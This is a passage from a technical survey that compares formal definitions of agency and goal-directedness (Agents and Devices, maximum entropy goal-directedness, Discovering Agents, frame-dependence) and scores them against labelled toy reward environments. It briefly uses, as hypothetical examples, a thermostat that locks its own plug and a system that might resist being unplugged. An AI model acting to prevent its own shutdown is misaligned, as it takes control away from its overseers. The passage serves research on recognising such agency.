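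| Trained policies with about half of their "stay put" actions replaced | less coherent | rated as coherent even more strongly |
| Trained policies with 70 to 80 actions changed so that the taxi gets stuck in loops | less coherent | no clear change |

The last test was based on the loop criterion. In an earlier version of the experiment, from April 2024, Xu reported that the classifiers' ratings agreed with intuition, including on policies altered in this way. That version rewarded only terminal states in the sparse group, and its networks learned the task in about one run in eight.

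To investigate the failure, Xu and Rivera changed every action in the corrupted policies but kept the taxi in place wherever it had stayed put before. The classifiers' ratings did not change. They had apparently learned to count how often a policy stays in the same state rather than to recognise goals. Xu and Rivera call the Taxi tests inconclusive.

A taxi can earn the drop-off reward only once, whereas an agent with randomly placed rewards can return to the same state and collect the reward repeatedly. According to the paper, this may explain the first result, that policies trained on the normal reward did not look like the sparse group. If so, the classifiers confused the sparsity of a reward with whether the agent can collect it repeatedly. The prize corridor and the button corridor differ in both respects.

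The paper also compared copies of the language model Llama-2-7B trained on maths problems, with either every token (a piece of text about as long as a short word) scored or only one or ten random tokens per sequence. A classifier was trained to recognise the training method from the models' internal activations, then tested on models trained on different maths problems. It correctly ranked the one-token models as the sparsest, followed by the ten-token models and then the every-token models. Its accuracy on models trained on every token was above 70%.

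This result provides little evidence about goals. The average score on a randomly chosen token equals the average score on all tokens, so the three methods reward the same behaviour and differ only in how noisy the training signal is. A definition that satisfies the invariance check should classify them the same way.

### Agents and devices

Comparing goals with random policies is a weak test of whether a system has a goal, because a system that always does the same thing hardly looks random but need not have a goal. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) instead compare goals with simple mechanisms. They build on Dennett's distinction between predicting a system's behaviour from its presumed beliefs and desires (the intentional stance) and predicting it from how the system works (the physical stance). MacDermott and colleagues base their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness,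 on the same idea.

In *Agents and Devices*, an observer considers two families of explanations for a sequence of actions. A device responds directly to its inputs. An agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for it, with an unknown rate of mistakes. The observer averages over all devices to find how probable the actions are if the system is a device, and over all goals and mistake rates to find how probable they are if it is an agent. Call these averages M_d and M_g. If both families were equally likely beforehand, then

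P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The averages have a simple form in small cases. Suppose a device has been in the same situation N times and took a certain action in n of them. If there are A possible actions, the observer assigns probability (n + 1)/(N + A) to that action next time. For an agent that has chosen optimally m times in t steps, the observer assigns probability (m + 1)/(t + 2) to another optimal choice. The observer therefore has to learn a device's behaviour separately in each situation, whereas an agent's optimal choices in one situation also raise the probability of optimal choices in others.

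The test environment was a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device could see only what was directly in front of it and remember its last action, which still allows 4²⁴ different deterministic devices. The possible goals were to reach one of the balloons.

| Behaviour | Verdict | Odds in favour of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | device | about 270 million to 1 |
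| Turns whenever it meets a wall | device | at least 30 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | agent | about 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | agent | about 7 × 10¹⁴ to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

The first five verdicts match what most people would probably say. The inefficient route gets higher odds than the direct one because it is longer and so gives the observer more evidence. The verdict on switching was reached only after agents were allowed to change goals occasionally. When each agent had to keep one goal throughout, the odds strongly favoured the device explanation.

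The wall-follower's result also depends heavily on the list of goals. One could describe its goal as avoiding walls, but that goal was not on the list. Another limitation is that the formula compares only two explanations, and both fit the random walk badly. Guessing each of the four directions with equal probability would have made the observed moves about 20 times as likely as the device explanation did. The authors did not collect other people's judgements, but they suggest that comparing these with the formula's results would be informative.

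For the nine examples, the natural goal to test is the reward function. Suppose the device can see the exact state and the observer watches an optimal agent from the start for five steps, or fewer if the run ends sooner. In the prize corridor, the agent takes five optimal steps, which have a probability of 1/6 under the agent hypothesis. Each step happens in a new cell, so their probability under the device hypothesis is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32. The probability that the system is an agent is therefore 0.84. At the lever, the observed behaviour has a probability of 1/6 under both hypotheses, so the probability that the system is an agent is 0.5.

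| Example | Probability of an agent | Verdict if above 0.5 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize and shaped corridors | 0.84 | agentic | agentic |
| Key corridor | 0.76 | agentic | agentic |
| Room reward | 0.67 | agentic | agentic |
| Lever | 0.5 | non-agentic | non-agentic |
| Button corridor | 0.5 | non-agentic | non-agentic |
| Off reward | 0.5 | non-agentic | non-agentic |
| Conveyor | 0.14 | non-agentic | non-agentic |
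| Thermostat | 0.63 | agentic | disputed |

The definition matches all eight undisputed labels, but it gets the button corridor right only because the agent starts in cell 0 and stays there. If the agent starts in cell 4, it moves back through five different cells and the probability that it is an agent rises to 0.84, although earning the reward still takes only a reflex. Allowing for a device that cannot see which cell it is in would bring the probability back to 0.5, because such a device explains "always back" perfectly well. But it would explain "always forward" equally well, so the prize and shaped corridors would become false negatives.

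Orseau and colleagues expect this dependence, since they call their definition relative and intend the result to reflect what the observer knows. It is also consistent with the view in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness only indicates how well a model fits. Testing the definition against fixed labels therefore requires choosing what the devices can sense before computing anything.

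Allowing every possible program as a device, with more weight on shorter programs, could avoid the need to choose a set of devices, but it limits how strongly the evidence can favour an agent. Some of those programs work out the best action for a goal and then take it, so any agent can also be described as a device by including the planning program. The extra length of that description sets a fixed limit on the odds in favour of an agent, however long one watches. Penalising slow programs reduces this problem, but if the penalty applies to devices' calculations and not to agents' planning, almost everything may look like an agent. A proposed remedy is to penalise complicated goals more heavily.

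Comparing the lengths of descriptions also explains why Dennett sees the thermostat as a borderline case. The rule "heat when it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room at the set temperature". AlphaGo's policy network is purely reactive, proposing Go moves without searching ahead, but describing its millions of weights takes far longer than stating the goal of winning. On this approach, a system can therefore count as an agent without planning when it acts.

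### Whether behaviour can reveal a goal at all

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) later gave a precise version of Shah's objection in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They attribute to a system beliefs about its environment and the goal of making some event happen at least once. The attribution is allowed if the system's behaviour would be the best way to achieve that goal if those beliefs were true. They show that a behaviour is uniquely optimal for some such combination of goal and beliefs if and only if it is deterministic. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

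Any deterministic behaviour is the only rational one for a system that believes it will permanently lose all chance of success if it ever acts differently. A system that acts at random is mixing several deterministic behaviours. If the mixture is optimal, each of those behaviours is optimal too, so the random behaviour is never the only rational one.

McGregor and colleagues describe this result as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and as a challenge for approaches like that of Orseau and colleagues. A goal can be attributed to every deterministic system, so watching a system can't show that it is the kind of thing that has a goal. All nine examples have a deterministic optimal policy, so if a definition required only that a goal can be attributed, all nine would count as agentic, and four of the eight labels would be correct.

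The challenge seems answerable in principle. Orseau and colleagues test whether a short list of goals predicts the actions better than a set of devices does, not whether some goal fits them. The theorem shows that the test's ability to tell agents from devices must depend entirely on which goals are listed or how they are weighted. If the list included the goal of acting exactly as the system acts, the twitching robot could pass as an agent.

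In the same framework, an attributed belief can differ from what an outside observer would conclude. Suppose a system's goal is to succeed at least once. On the first step it either succeeds and enters environment X, which happens 90% of the time, or fails and enters environment Y, and it can't tell the two apart. A second success would require action A in X, while a first success would require action B in Y. The best choice is always B, because in X the system has already achieved its goal. An observer who saw it choose B might think it believed it was in Y, although X is more likely. The framework shows that a rational system of this kind may update its beliefs as if it had not yet succeeded. Inferring a goal from behaviour therefore requires care about beliefs as well. The nine examples avoid this complication by letting the agent see the full state.

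*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) also drops the comparison between agents and devices. Its test is whether a system's internal workings are consistent with holding beliefs about hidden parts of its surroundings, updating those beliefs and acting optimally on them. This can rule out systems whose internal states do not fit a proposed interpretation. However, the test applies to a system together with a particular problem, and it cannot be applied to a reward function alone, which has no internal states to check.

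McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not yet determine which attributions are better or more natural than others. They suspect that this depends on limits on what a system can compute or remember. Such limits could rule out some contrived goals, since a small system cannot follow an arbitrarily long list of prescribed actions. But the limits would help little in the corridor, where "always forward" and "always back" require no memory.

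## Definitions based on prediction and on response to change

Orseau and colleagues compare a goal with rival mechanisms, so their result depends on which mechanisms they list. We can avoid the list by measuring how much better the goal predicts the behaviour than a blind guess does.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues do this with maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They first need a model of what a system would do if it pursued a goal with limited skill. For every expected return that some policy achieves, they take the most random policy with that return, because a less random one would assume something more about the system. These "soft-optimal" policies have the form

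π_β(a | s) = e^(βQ_β(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(βQ_β(s, b)).

β is the degree of rationality. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, a large β makes the best action almost certain, and a negative β makes bad actions more likely than good ones. Q_β is like an ordinary action value, except that it replaces the value of the best next action with a smoothed maximum, (1/β) log Σ e^(βQ_β).

The score of a policy π is

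MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/A))],

where A is the number of available actions and the sum covers all the decisions in a run. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts an action, and the second how well a uniform guess does.

Suppose the mouse that sees cheese on its left or right moves towards it with probability 0.8. The best-fitting soft-optimal policy does the same. It gives the mouse's moves an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a uniform guess, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69. With logarithms to base 2, the two scores are 0.28 bits and 1 bit.

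MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the score. It stays the same if one adds a constant to the utility or multiplies it by any nonzero number. It lies between 0, which a random policy gets, and the sum of log A over all decisions. It is 0 for any goal that the system cannot influence. The proof of the first property extends to the rest of the invariance check, because the soft-optimal policies depend on the reward function only through the expected returns of policies. Redistribution does not change these returns, and shaping shifts them by a constant.

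*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects that without cheese, every way of moving is optimal, so a mouse that wanders at random would seem to be pursuing cheese. It accepts that the third property may answer this objection, but is less sure about a mouse that ends up in a black hole however it moves. The formula also gives 0 in that case. All policies have the same return, so the only soft-optimal policy is the random one, which predicts no better than a uniform guess. The conveyor gets 0 for the same reason.

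### Experiments on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a 4 by 10 grid with a cliff along the top row. The agent gets a reward of 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere, and wind pushes it an extra square towards the cliff 30% of the time. They computed two scores for each policy, one for the actual reward function and the other for the best-fitting reward function that a small neural network could find.

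In one experiment they enlarged the goal and scored an optimal policy each time:

| Length of goal (squares) | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best-fitting reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

They conclude that success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal, although the score rises slightly at the last step. The second column stays high because the optimal policy always moves toward the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicts it better. In the first row, the best-fitting reward should score at least as high as the actual one, but it scores lower because the search can miss the best fit. The search results are therefore only lower bounds.

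The other experiment made the policy worse by having it act at random part of the time. With random actions 10% of the time, the score was 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best-fitting reward. At 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9.

The score at 10% is surprisingly low for a policy that is still nearly optimal, probably because a single β has to fit every decision. Suppose an agent makes two separate choices, one worth 1 point and the other 100, and gets each right nine times in ten. To allow for the occasional 100-point mistake, β has to be so low that the model predicts an almost random choice when only 1 point is at stake. The agent then scores 0.54 bits, about half of the 1.06 bits it would get if each choice had its own β. MEG therefore penalises an agent that makes large mistakes as often as small ones.

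### Scores on the nine examples

To apply MEG to a reward function, one can treat the function as the goal and its optimal policy as the behaviour. When only one action is optimal, it can be predicted almost perfectly with a high β, so a choice among n actions adds log₂ n bits to the score. The third column of the table leaves out the reward function being tested and shows the highest score that any goal depending only on states can reach.

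| Example | Total (bits) | Per choice (bits) | Total for the best goal over states (bits) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize and shaped corridors | 5 | 1 | 5 | agentic |
| Key corridor | 4 | 1 | 4 | agentic |
| Room reward | 2.58 | 1.29 | 2.58 | agentic |
| Lever | 1 per pull, without end | 1 | 0 | non-agentic |
| Button corridor | 1 per step, without end | 1 | 1 per step, without end | non-agentic |
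| Off reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | non-agentic |
| Conveyor | 0 | 0 | 0 | non-agentic |
| Thermostat | 1 per step, without end | 1 | 1 per step, without end | disputed |

Longer runs tend to get higher totals. A cut-off of 2 bits matches six of the eight undisputed labels, but the lever and the button corridor score far above every agentic example. Discounting later decisions by a factor of 0.9 per step doesn't help, because those two then score 10 bits each and the prize corridor scores 4.1. The score per choice is the same for the lever and the prize corridor, and no cut-off on it matches more than five labels.

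Using goals over states gives better results, with seven labels correct at the same cut-off. The lever's score drops to 0 because pulling it never changes the state. The button corridor is still mislabelled because "always back" is also the best way to stay in cell 0.

However, changing the buttons in the start state can make the cut-off misclassify both the off reward and the room reward. Suppose the start state had eight buttons, one leading to the off state and seven to the hub. The off reward would score 3 bits, although switching off would still take one press. The room reward's score would fall to 1.78 bits, because seven of the eight buttons would be equally good.

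The more basic problem is that MEG measures whether a system pursues a goal, and an optimal policy pursues any goal as well as possible. Fifty pulls in a row are strong evidence that a system is trying to pull the lever, but not that pulling it takes planning. This problem is worse for MEG than for Orseau and colleagues' method, because MEG compares goal-based predictions with a uniform guess, while their method compares them with devices that could explain a simple habit as well as a goal could.

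A single policy can also score highly for very different goals. An agent that always goes forward from cell 0 scores 5 bits for the prize and 5 bits for a penalty on each step back, which looks like a reflex. It also scores 5 bits for the reward in the button corridor, because it earns the lowest possible return there and MEG treats the worst policy like the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for policies that do worse than random ones. That would distinguish the button reward from the other two, but not the prize from the penalty.

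*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises a similar problem about how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse might be after a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and all three goals could predict the same moves.

MEG also has trouble separating final goals from instrumental ones. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a target only through certain intermediate variables, it is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. In the key corridor, the first step affects the prize only by putting the key in the agent's hands, so that step scores at least as high for the key as for the prize. This helps an observer who can't see far into the future, because a long-term goal produces evidence in the short term. But it also means that fetching a key to get a prize looks the same as collecting keys for their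 own sake.

### Separating goals from skill

A low score on a measure of behaviour can mean that a system does not pursue the goal, or that it tries and fails. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this by measuring a model's skills separately. Their score is

(actual return − random return) / (return with full use of its skills − random return).

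Suppose a model has to stack two of five blocks into the tallest possible tower. A random pair reaches 15 cm, the model's skill at measuring blocks would let it reach 17 cm, and it actually reaches 16 cm. Its score is 0.5 because it achieved half of the improvement over a random pair that its skill allowed. A model that was worse at measuring blocks but made full use of the skill it had would score 1.

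Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models in spring 2025 on four tasks with three to five blocks. Each measurement had an error of about 10%, but the models could measure as often as they liked. Most models did not make full use of their skills, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat.

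The result shows that a policy's pursuit of a goal need not match its ability to achieve it in practice. But the score does not help classify reward functions, because an optimal policy with no limits on its skill scores 1 in all of the nine examples except the conveyor, where the formula divides zero by zero.

Mistaken beliefs can also make a system look aimless. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from the internal activations of the language model GPT-OSS-20B. It identified the contents of about 70% of cells correctly, and placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions. They compared the language model's moves with the best moves on the reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the reconstructed one.

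Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. In an open grid, two of the four directions are often optimal, so some wrong moves would be optimal in the reconstructed grid by chance. Overall, about 83% of the model's moves were optimal in the reconstructed grid, compared with 87% in the real grid, so the reconstruction predicted its moves less well. When the researchers altered the activations used for the reconstruction, one layer at a time, the model's choices didn't change.

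### Adapting to a changed world

One can also test whether a system pursues a goal by changing its environment and seeing whether it adjusts. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They contrast agents with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but it would not grow if someone widened the pipe.

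In their main example, a mouse steps left or right on ice. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Stepping right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and stepping left with probability 0.3. If the ice got worse and the mouse slipped with probability 0.75, these two probabilities would swap, and a mouse that knew about the ice would step left.

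Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into a procedure. Their model of the mouse contains ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, and "mechanisms" that govern them, such as the iciness of the floor, the usual place of the cheese and the mouse's policy. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, lets the system learn about the change, and records whether its policy changes.

Further experiments identify the system's goals. If the mouse's position no longer affected its chance of getting cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so its position matters to it only as a means. If its steps no longer affected anything, it would also stop adapting to where the cheese is, so it must have been adapting because of the consequences of its steps. Unlike MEG, this procedure can distinguish final goals from instrumental ones. Kenton and colleagues prove that it correctly identifies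 decisions and goals under several assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally and break ties in a fixed order.

### Moving the food

*Levels of Agency Demo* (2024), an interactive web page, offers a simpler test. Three movers on a grid go right towards a piece of food, and at first they behave identically. If the user moves the food, the first mover still goes right, because it is programmed only to go right, while the other two follow the food. If the user draws a wall in front of the food, one of these two keeps heading straight for the food and the other plans a way round the wall.

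The last row of the table adds a change that the web page does not include, swapping the controls so that "up" moves the mover down.

| Change | Fixed mover | Tracker | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food in a new place | does not adapt | adapts | adapts |
| Wall in front of the food | does not adapt | does not adapt | adapts |
| Controls swapped without notice | does not adapt | does not adapt | does not adapt |

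The definition in *Discovering Agents* requires a stronger test than moving the food. The tracker's program takes the food's position as input and returns a direction, and the program stays the same wherever the food is. If its controls were swapped, the tracker would walk away from the food. If they were disconnected, it would still turn towards the food, although turning would achieve nothing. A wall also changes what the actions do, so the planner passes a test of this kind that the tracker fails. To handle changed controls as well, the planner would have to learn how its controls work.

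### Whether the creation process counts

The thermostat fails in the same way as the tracker. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a trained policy that no longer learns is usually not an agent, but the training process that produced it is. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the same definition under the name "functional agency".

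One objection is that this definition counts too many things as agents. If somebody picked the rock to fit the pipe, the rock and the person together would qualify. So would a knee reflex together with the evolution that shaped it. Most people think of an agent as a particular object or animal, without its history.

Kenton and colleagues reply that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, so investigating goal-directed behaviour often means examining that process too. Their example is a system that recommends content by predicting clicks from a model of the user. If the model comes from data on how people reacted to earlier recommendations, a change in how recommendations shift opinions would change the model and then the recommendations. Someone who examined only the finished system would miss this, and might conclude that the system has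 no incentive to change the user's opinions because it optimises only the model's predictions.

The reply is convincing for safety, where the practical question is what a training process will produce. It is a weaker reason to call the rock and its chooser one agent, because the chooser alone explains everything the pair does.

MacDermott and colleagues object that *Discovering Agents* does not define what counts as a mechanism. Its procedure finds an agent in a model of the mouse that lists the mechanisms as separate variables, but not in an equivalent model that leaves them out. Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining many repeated trials and counting a change as a change of mechanism if it lasts through all of them, but not if it occurs within a single trial. This rule is usable for mice and training runs, but not for a situation that happens only once.

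### The causal test for reward functions

Testing a reward function automatically includes the creation process, because one computes a new optimal policy for each changed environment. A natural rule is to call a reward function agentic if some change in the effects of actions would change which policies are optimal.

| Example | Change | New optimal policy | Verdict | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
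| Prize and shaped corridors | forward and back swap effects | always press back | agentic | agentic |
| Key corridor | forward and back swap effects | swap every press | agentic | agentic |
| Room reward | the two actions at the start swap effects | take the other action | agentic | agentic |
| Off reward | the two actions at the start swap effects | take the other action | agentic | non-agentic |
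| Conveyor | back now moves the agent back | always go forward | agentic | non-agentic |
| Button corridor | forward and back swap effects | press forward in cell 4 | agentic | non-agentic |
| Lever | none possible, with one state | unchanged | non-agentic | non-agentic |
| Thermostat | heating now cools | never heat | agentic | disputed |

The rule gets five of the eight undisputed labels right. It mislabels the button corridor because the run can end. After the swap, pressing back in cell 4 earns 1 and ends the run, while moving between cells 3 and 4 earns about 4.7. If the run never ended, the agent would press back everywhere, whatever the buttons did, and the rule would label the corridor correctly.

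MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, point out that a system can adapt more or less quickly and effectively, and to more or fewer kinds of change. If we measure the degree of adaptation by counting the cells in which the swap changes the best action, the prize corridor scores five out of five and the button corridor scores one out of five. But treating adaptation as a matter of degree does not solve the problems with the off reward or the conveyor. The off reward depends on an outcome, so the agent goes to the off state wherever that state is placed. The conveyor has the same reward function as the prize corridor, so a rule that considers all possible transitions has to treat the two alike.

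This rule therefore detects whether a reward depends on outcomes, which is only part of what the labels capture. If heating starts to cool the thermostat's room, an agent rewarded for comfort stops heating, while an agent rewarded for pressing the heat button continues. The rule does its part well, since it can distinguish these two rewards even though they are equivalent in the original room.

However, the rule's result can change under redistribution. In the original room, redistribution can turn the reward for comfort into a flat 1 for heating and 0.5 for not heating, and no change to the heater would affect the optimal policy for that reward. This is acceptable for a definition that covers many environments, because such a definition only has to give the same result under scaling and shaping, and the rule does.

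MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG in changed environments might combine the strengths of the two approaches. The thermostat is an example, if we use the version of MEG that is negative for policies worse than random. A fixed policy of always pressing the heat button scores 1 bit per step for comfort with a normal heater and −1 with a reversed one, so it averages 0. For pressing the button, it scores 1 in both cases. Under the combined measure, the policy therefore correctly counts as pursuing pressing but not comfort. However, the lever would still get the maximum score.

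### Frames of reference

Whether the tracker adapts depends on whether the food's position counts as part of the world or as an input to the tracker's program. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that all judgements of agency depend on choices of this kind. It defines a frame of reference as four such choices: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables could cause its actions, what makes pursuit of a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

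The paper argues for each in turn. One can draw the boundary around a person holding a stick to include or exclude the stick. If any goal counts, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has 20 degrees as its goal. A policy that gives a fixed action for each state adapts if adapting only means reacting to the state, but not if the rule itself has to change. The argument is philosophical, and the paper leaves a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to later work.

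*Discovering Agents* gives an example in which the decision and goal that its procedure identifies depend on which variables the model includes. A designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and it gives a correct or incorrect reading. When the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the reading, the procedure identifies the blueprint as the decision and a correct reading as the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the model omits the blueprint, and the goal if it omits the reading.

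The boundary between agent and environment can be a matter of convention. In the formal model of *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), swapping actions with observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) observe that the field has a standard model of the environment, the Markov decision process, but no standard model of the agent.

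*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* also calls the choice of frame arbitrary, which goes further than its examples support. Speed depends on a frame of reference too, but someone who wants to know whether a car will stop in time has good reason to measure it relative to the road. Likewise, someone who worries that a system will resist being unplugged has good reason to include the plug. The paper leaves open how to choose a frame and mentions predictive usefulness as one possible principle.

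For labels on reward functions, much of the frame is already settled, because the written description of the environment specifies the actions and the reward function specifies the goal. The verdict can still depend on what the states record and which changes to the environment count. For example, if the state records a lever's position, a reward for the lever being down depends on an outcome, and the causal test classifies it as agentic, even though most people would see little difference between that reward and one for pulling the lever.

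A label should therefore be reported with these choices, and a test should apply the definition under the same ones. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, for example, specifies for its own definition of an agent which variables count as outside the system and how many steps ahead to look, and it compares systems only when these choices match.

Judges may also disagree about the thermostat because they use different frames. A judge who assumes the heater will keep working sees a reflex, while one who imagines it failing sees an agent that would change what it does. A researcher could ask each judge for two labels, one for the original room and one for a room where the heater may start cooling the air. If the judges agreed on both labels, their dispute would have been about the frame rather than agency.

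## Comparing definitions with labels and revising them

The table below shows each candidate's verdicts on the same eight examples. A means agentic, N means non-agentic, and a cross marks a verdict that differs from the label. "Pairs" counts how many of the three minimal pairs the candidate gets entirely right: the prize and button corridors, the prize corridor and the conveyor, and the room and off rewards. The last column shows whether the verdict stays the same when the reward function is rewritten without changing how policies rank.

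| Candidate | Prize | Shaped | Key | Room | Lever | Button | Conveyor | Off | Right | Pairs | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Label* | A | A | A | A | N | N | N | N | | | |
| Sparsity, cut-off 25% | A | N ✗ | A | A | N | N | A ✗ | A ✗ | 5 | 1 | no |
| Lowest share among equivalent rewards, cut-off 25% | A | A | A | A | N | N | A ✗ | A ✗ | 6 | 1 | yes |
| Lookahead depth of 2 or more | A | N ✗ | A | A | N | N | N | N | 7 | 3 | no |
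| Depth, random reference policy | N ✗ | N ✗ | N ✗ | N ✗ | N | N | N | N | 4 | 0 | yes |
| Depth, worst reference policy | A | A | A | A | N | N | N | N | 8 | 3 | yes |
| Preference for higher POWER | N ✗ | N ✗ | N ✗ | A | N | A ✗ | N | N | 4 | 1 | yes |
| Positive empowerment at the start | A | A | A | A | N | A ✗ | N | A ✗ | 6 | 1 | yes, but ignores the reward |
| Xu, Ngo and Soto's score above 1 | A | A | A | A | N | A ✗ | N | N | 7 | 2 | yes |
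| The same, rewarding only permanent states | A | A | A | A | N | N | N | N | 8 | 3 | yes |
| Orseau and colleagues' agent probability above 0.5 | A | A | A | A | N | N | N | N | 8 | 3 | yes |
| MEG for the reward itself, cut-off 2 bits | A | A | A | A | A ✗ | A ✗ | N | N | 6 | 2 | yes |
| MEG for the best goal over states, cut-off 2 bits | A | A | A | A | N | A ✗ | N | N | 7 | 2 | yes |
| Causal test | A | A | A | A | N | A ✗ | A ✗ | A ✗ | 5 | 0 | to scaling and shaping only |

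The table leaves out two graded measures that have no natural cut-off. Sensitivity to mistakes matches at most five labels at any cut-off, and Kapelko's distance from an ideal agentic objective matches at most four.

### Reading the table

Whether a definition gives the same classifications when the rewards are rewritten matters more than how many labels it matches. Lookahead depth matches seven labels, but rewriting the rewards can reverse its classification of six of the eight examples, so its score depends on how someone happened to write the rewards.

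Most rows use a cut-off to turn a graded score into a verdict, and some cut-offs are easier to justify than others. A lookahead depth of 2 is the smallest at which considering only the next reward is not enough. A score of 1 on Xu, Ngo and Soto's measure means that random rewards and random choice are equally likely to produce the policy. The cut-offs of 25% for sparsity and 2 bits for MEG have no comparable justification. The 2-bit cut-off works because it happens to fall between the scores for the off reward (1 bit) and the room reward (2.58 bits). If the hub had two rooms instead of three, the room reward would score exactly 2 bits.

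One can avoid cut-offs by checking only whether a score ranks the agentic example in each minimal pair above the non-agentic one. Sparsity does slightly better on this test than in the table. It ranks the prize corridor (10%) ahead of the conveyor (20%), although both fall on the same side of the 25% cut-off, but it ties on the room and off rewards. MEG for the reward itself does worse, because it scores the button corridor far above the prize corridor. Changing the cut-off can't fix a tie or a reversed order, so these are faults in the measures themselves.

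Errors on minimal pairs are more informative than the total number of correct labels, as the causal test shows. It gets five labels right, the same as sparsity, but gets no pair right. It is correct on the four agentic examples only because it classifies everything except the lever as agentic. An error on a pair also helps to locate the fault, because the two examples differ in only one component. For example, the causal test fails on the pair of the prize corridor and the conveyor because it ignores the actual transitions. An error on the lever would be harder to diagnose, because the lever differs from the other examples in its size, its actions and its lack of an ending.

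*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) contains a similar test of definitions of actual causation, which say when one particular event caused another. Beckers compared rival definitions on six very similar examples to see which could handle them consistently. For the other examples, Beckers relied almost entirely on the intuitions of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who had proposed the leading rival definitions. Someone with a new definition of agency could likewise take labels from people who favour a different definition.

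### Fitting a definition to the examples

A high total is weaker evidence for a definition if several definitions were tried. If a definition's answers were decided by coin tosses, it would get at least seven of the eight examples right with probability 9/256, or about 3.5%. With ten independent definitions of this kind, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − (247/256)¹⁰, or about 30%.

Being free to choose the cut-off makes a score more likely to succeed by luck. Suppose a score ranks the eight examples at random, without ties. The four agentic and four non-agentic labels can fall in that ranking in 70 equally likely ways, and in 8 of them some cut-off classifies at least seven examples correctly. The score therefore has an 11% chance of succeeding, and with ten independent scores of this kind, the chance that at least one succeeds is 70%.

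Invariance also reduces the number of independent tests from eight to seven, because an invariant definition must classify the prize and shaped corridors the same way. If coin tosses decided the classifications, with one toss for those two corridors and one for each of the other six examples, the definition would get at least seven of the eight examples right with probability 7/128, or about 5.5%.

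Six of the thirteen candidates in the table get at least seven labels right. Coin tosses would be expected to produce only about 0.5 such candidates, so luck is not the main explanation. Some of the six were sensible to begin with, but others were revised after comparison with the labels. One revision replaced the random reference policy with the worst one after the random policy failed, and another replaced the reward itself with goals over states after the lever scored far too high.

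The three candidate definitions that match all eight labels each fail on other examples. Depth with the worst reference policy does not classify the thermostat that locks its own plug as agentic. Rewarding only permanent states fails when the prize corridor returns the agent to the start instead of ending the run. Orseau and colleagues' definition wrongly classifies the button corridor as agentic if the agent starts in cell 4.

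The simplest safeguard is to hold some examples back. The researcher labels them at the same time as the others, but computes nothing on them until the definition is final. An example that has prompted a revision is no longer held out, so each round of revision requires new ones. Each round also needs a fairly large number of them. A definition that gets one example in ten wrong would pass eight new ones 43% of the time, and it takes 29 to bring that chance below 5%. These figures hold only if the new examples are a fair sample of the cases people care about, which is doubtful for hand-built environments.

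A critic who knows the formula can find errors with fewer examples. Thorstad's Dreamland reversed the verdicts of the POWER-based rule with only four states, and eight buttons in the start state were enough to make MEG's cut-off fail. These examples show where a definition fails but not how often, because the critic was looking for failures. Someone other than the critic should label them, since a critic who wants the definition to fail has a reason to prefer one label.

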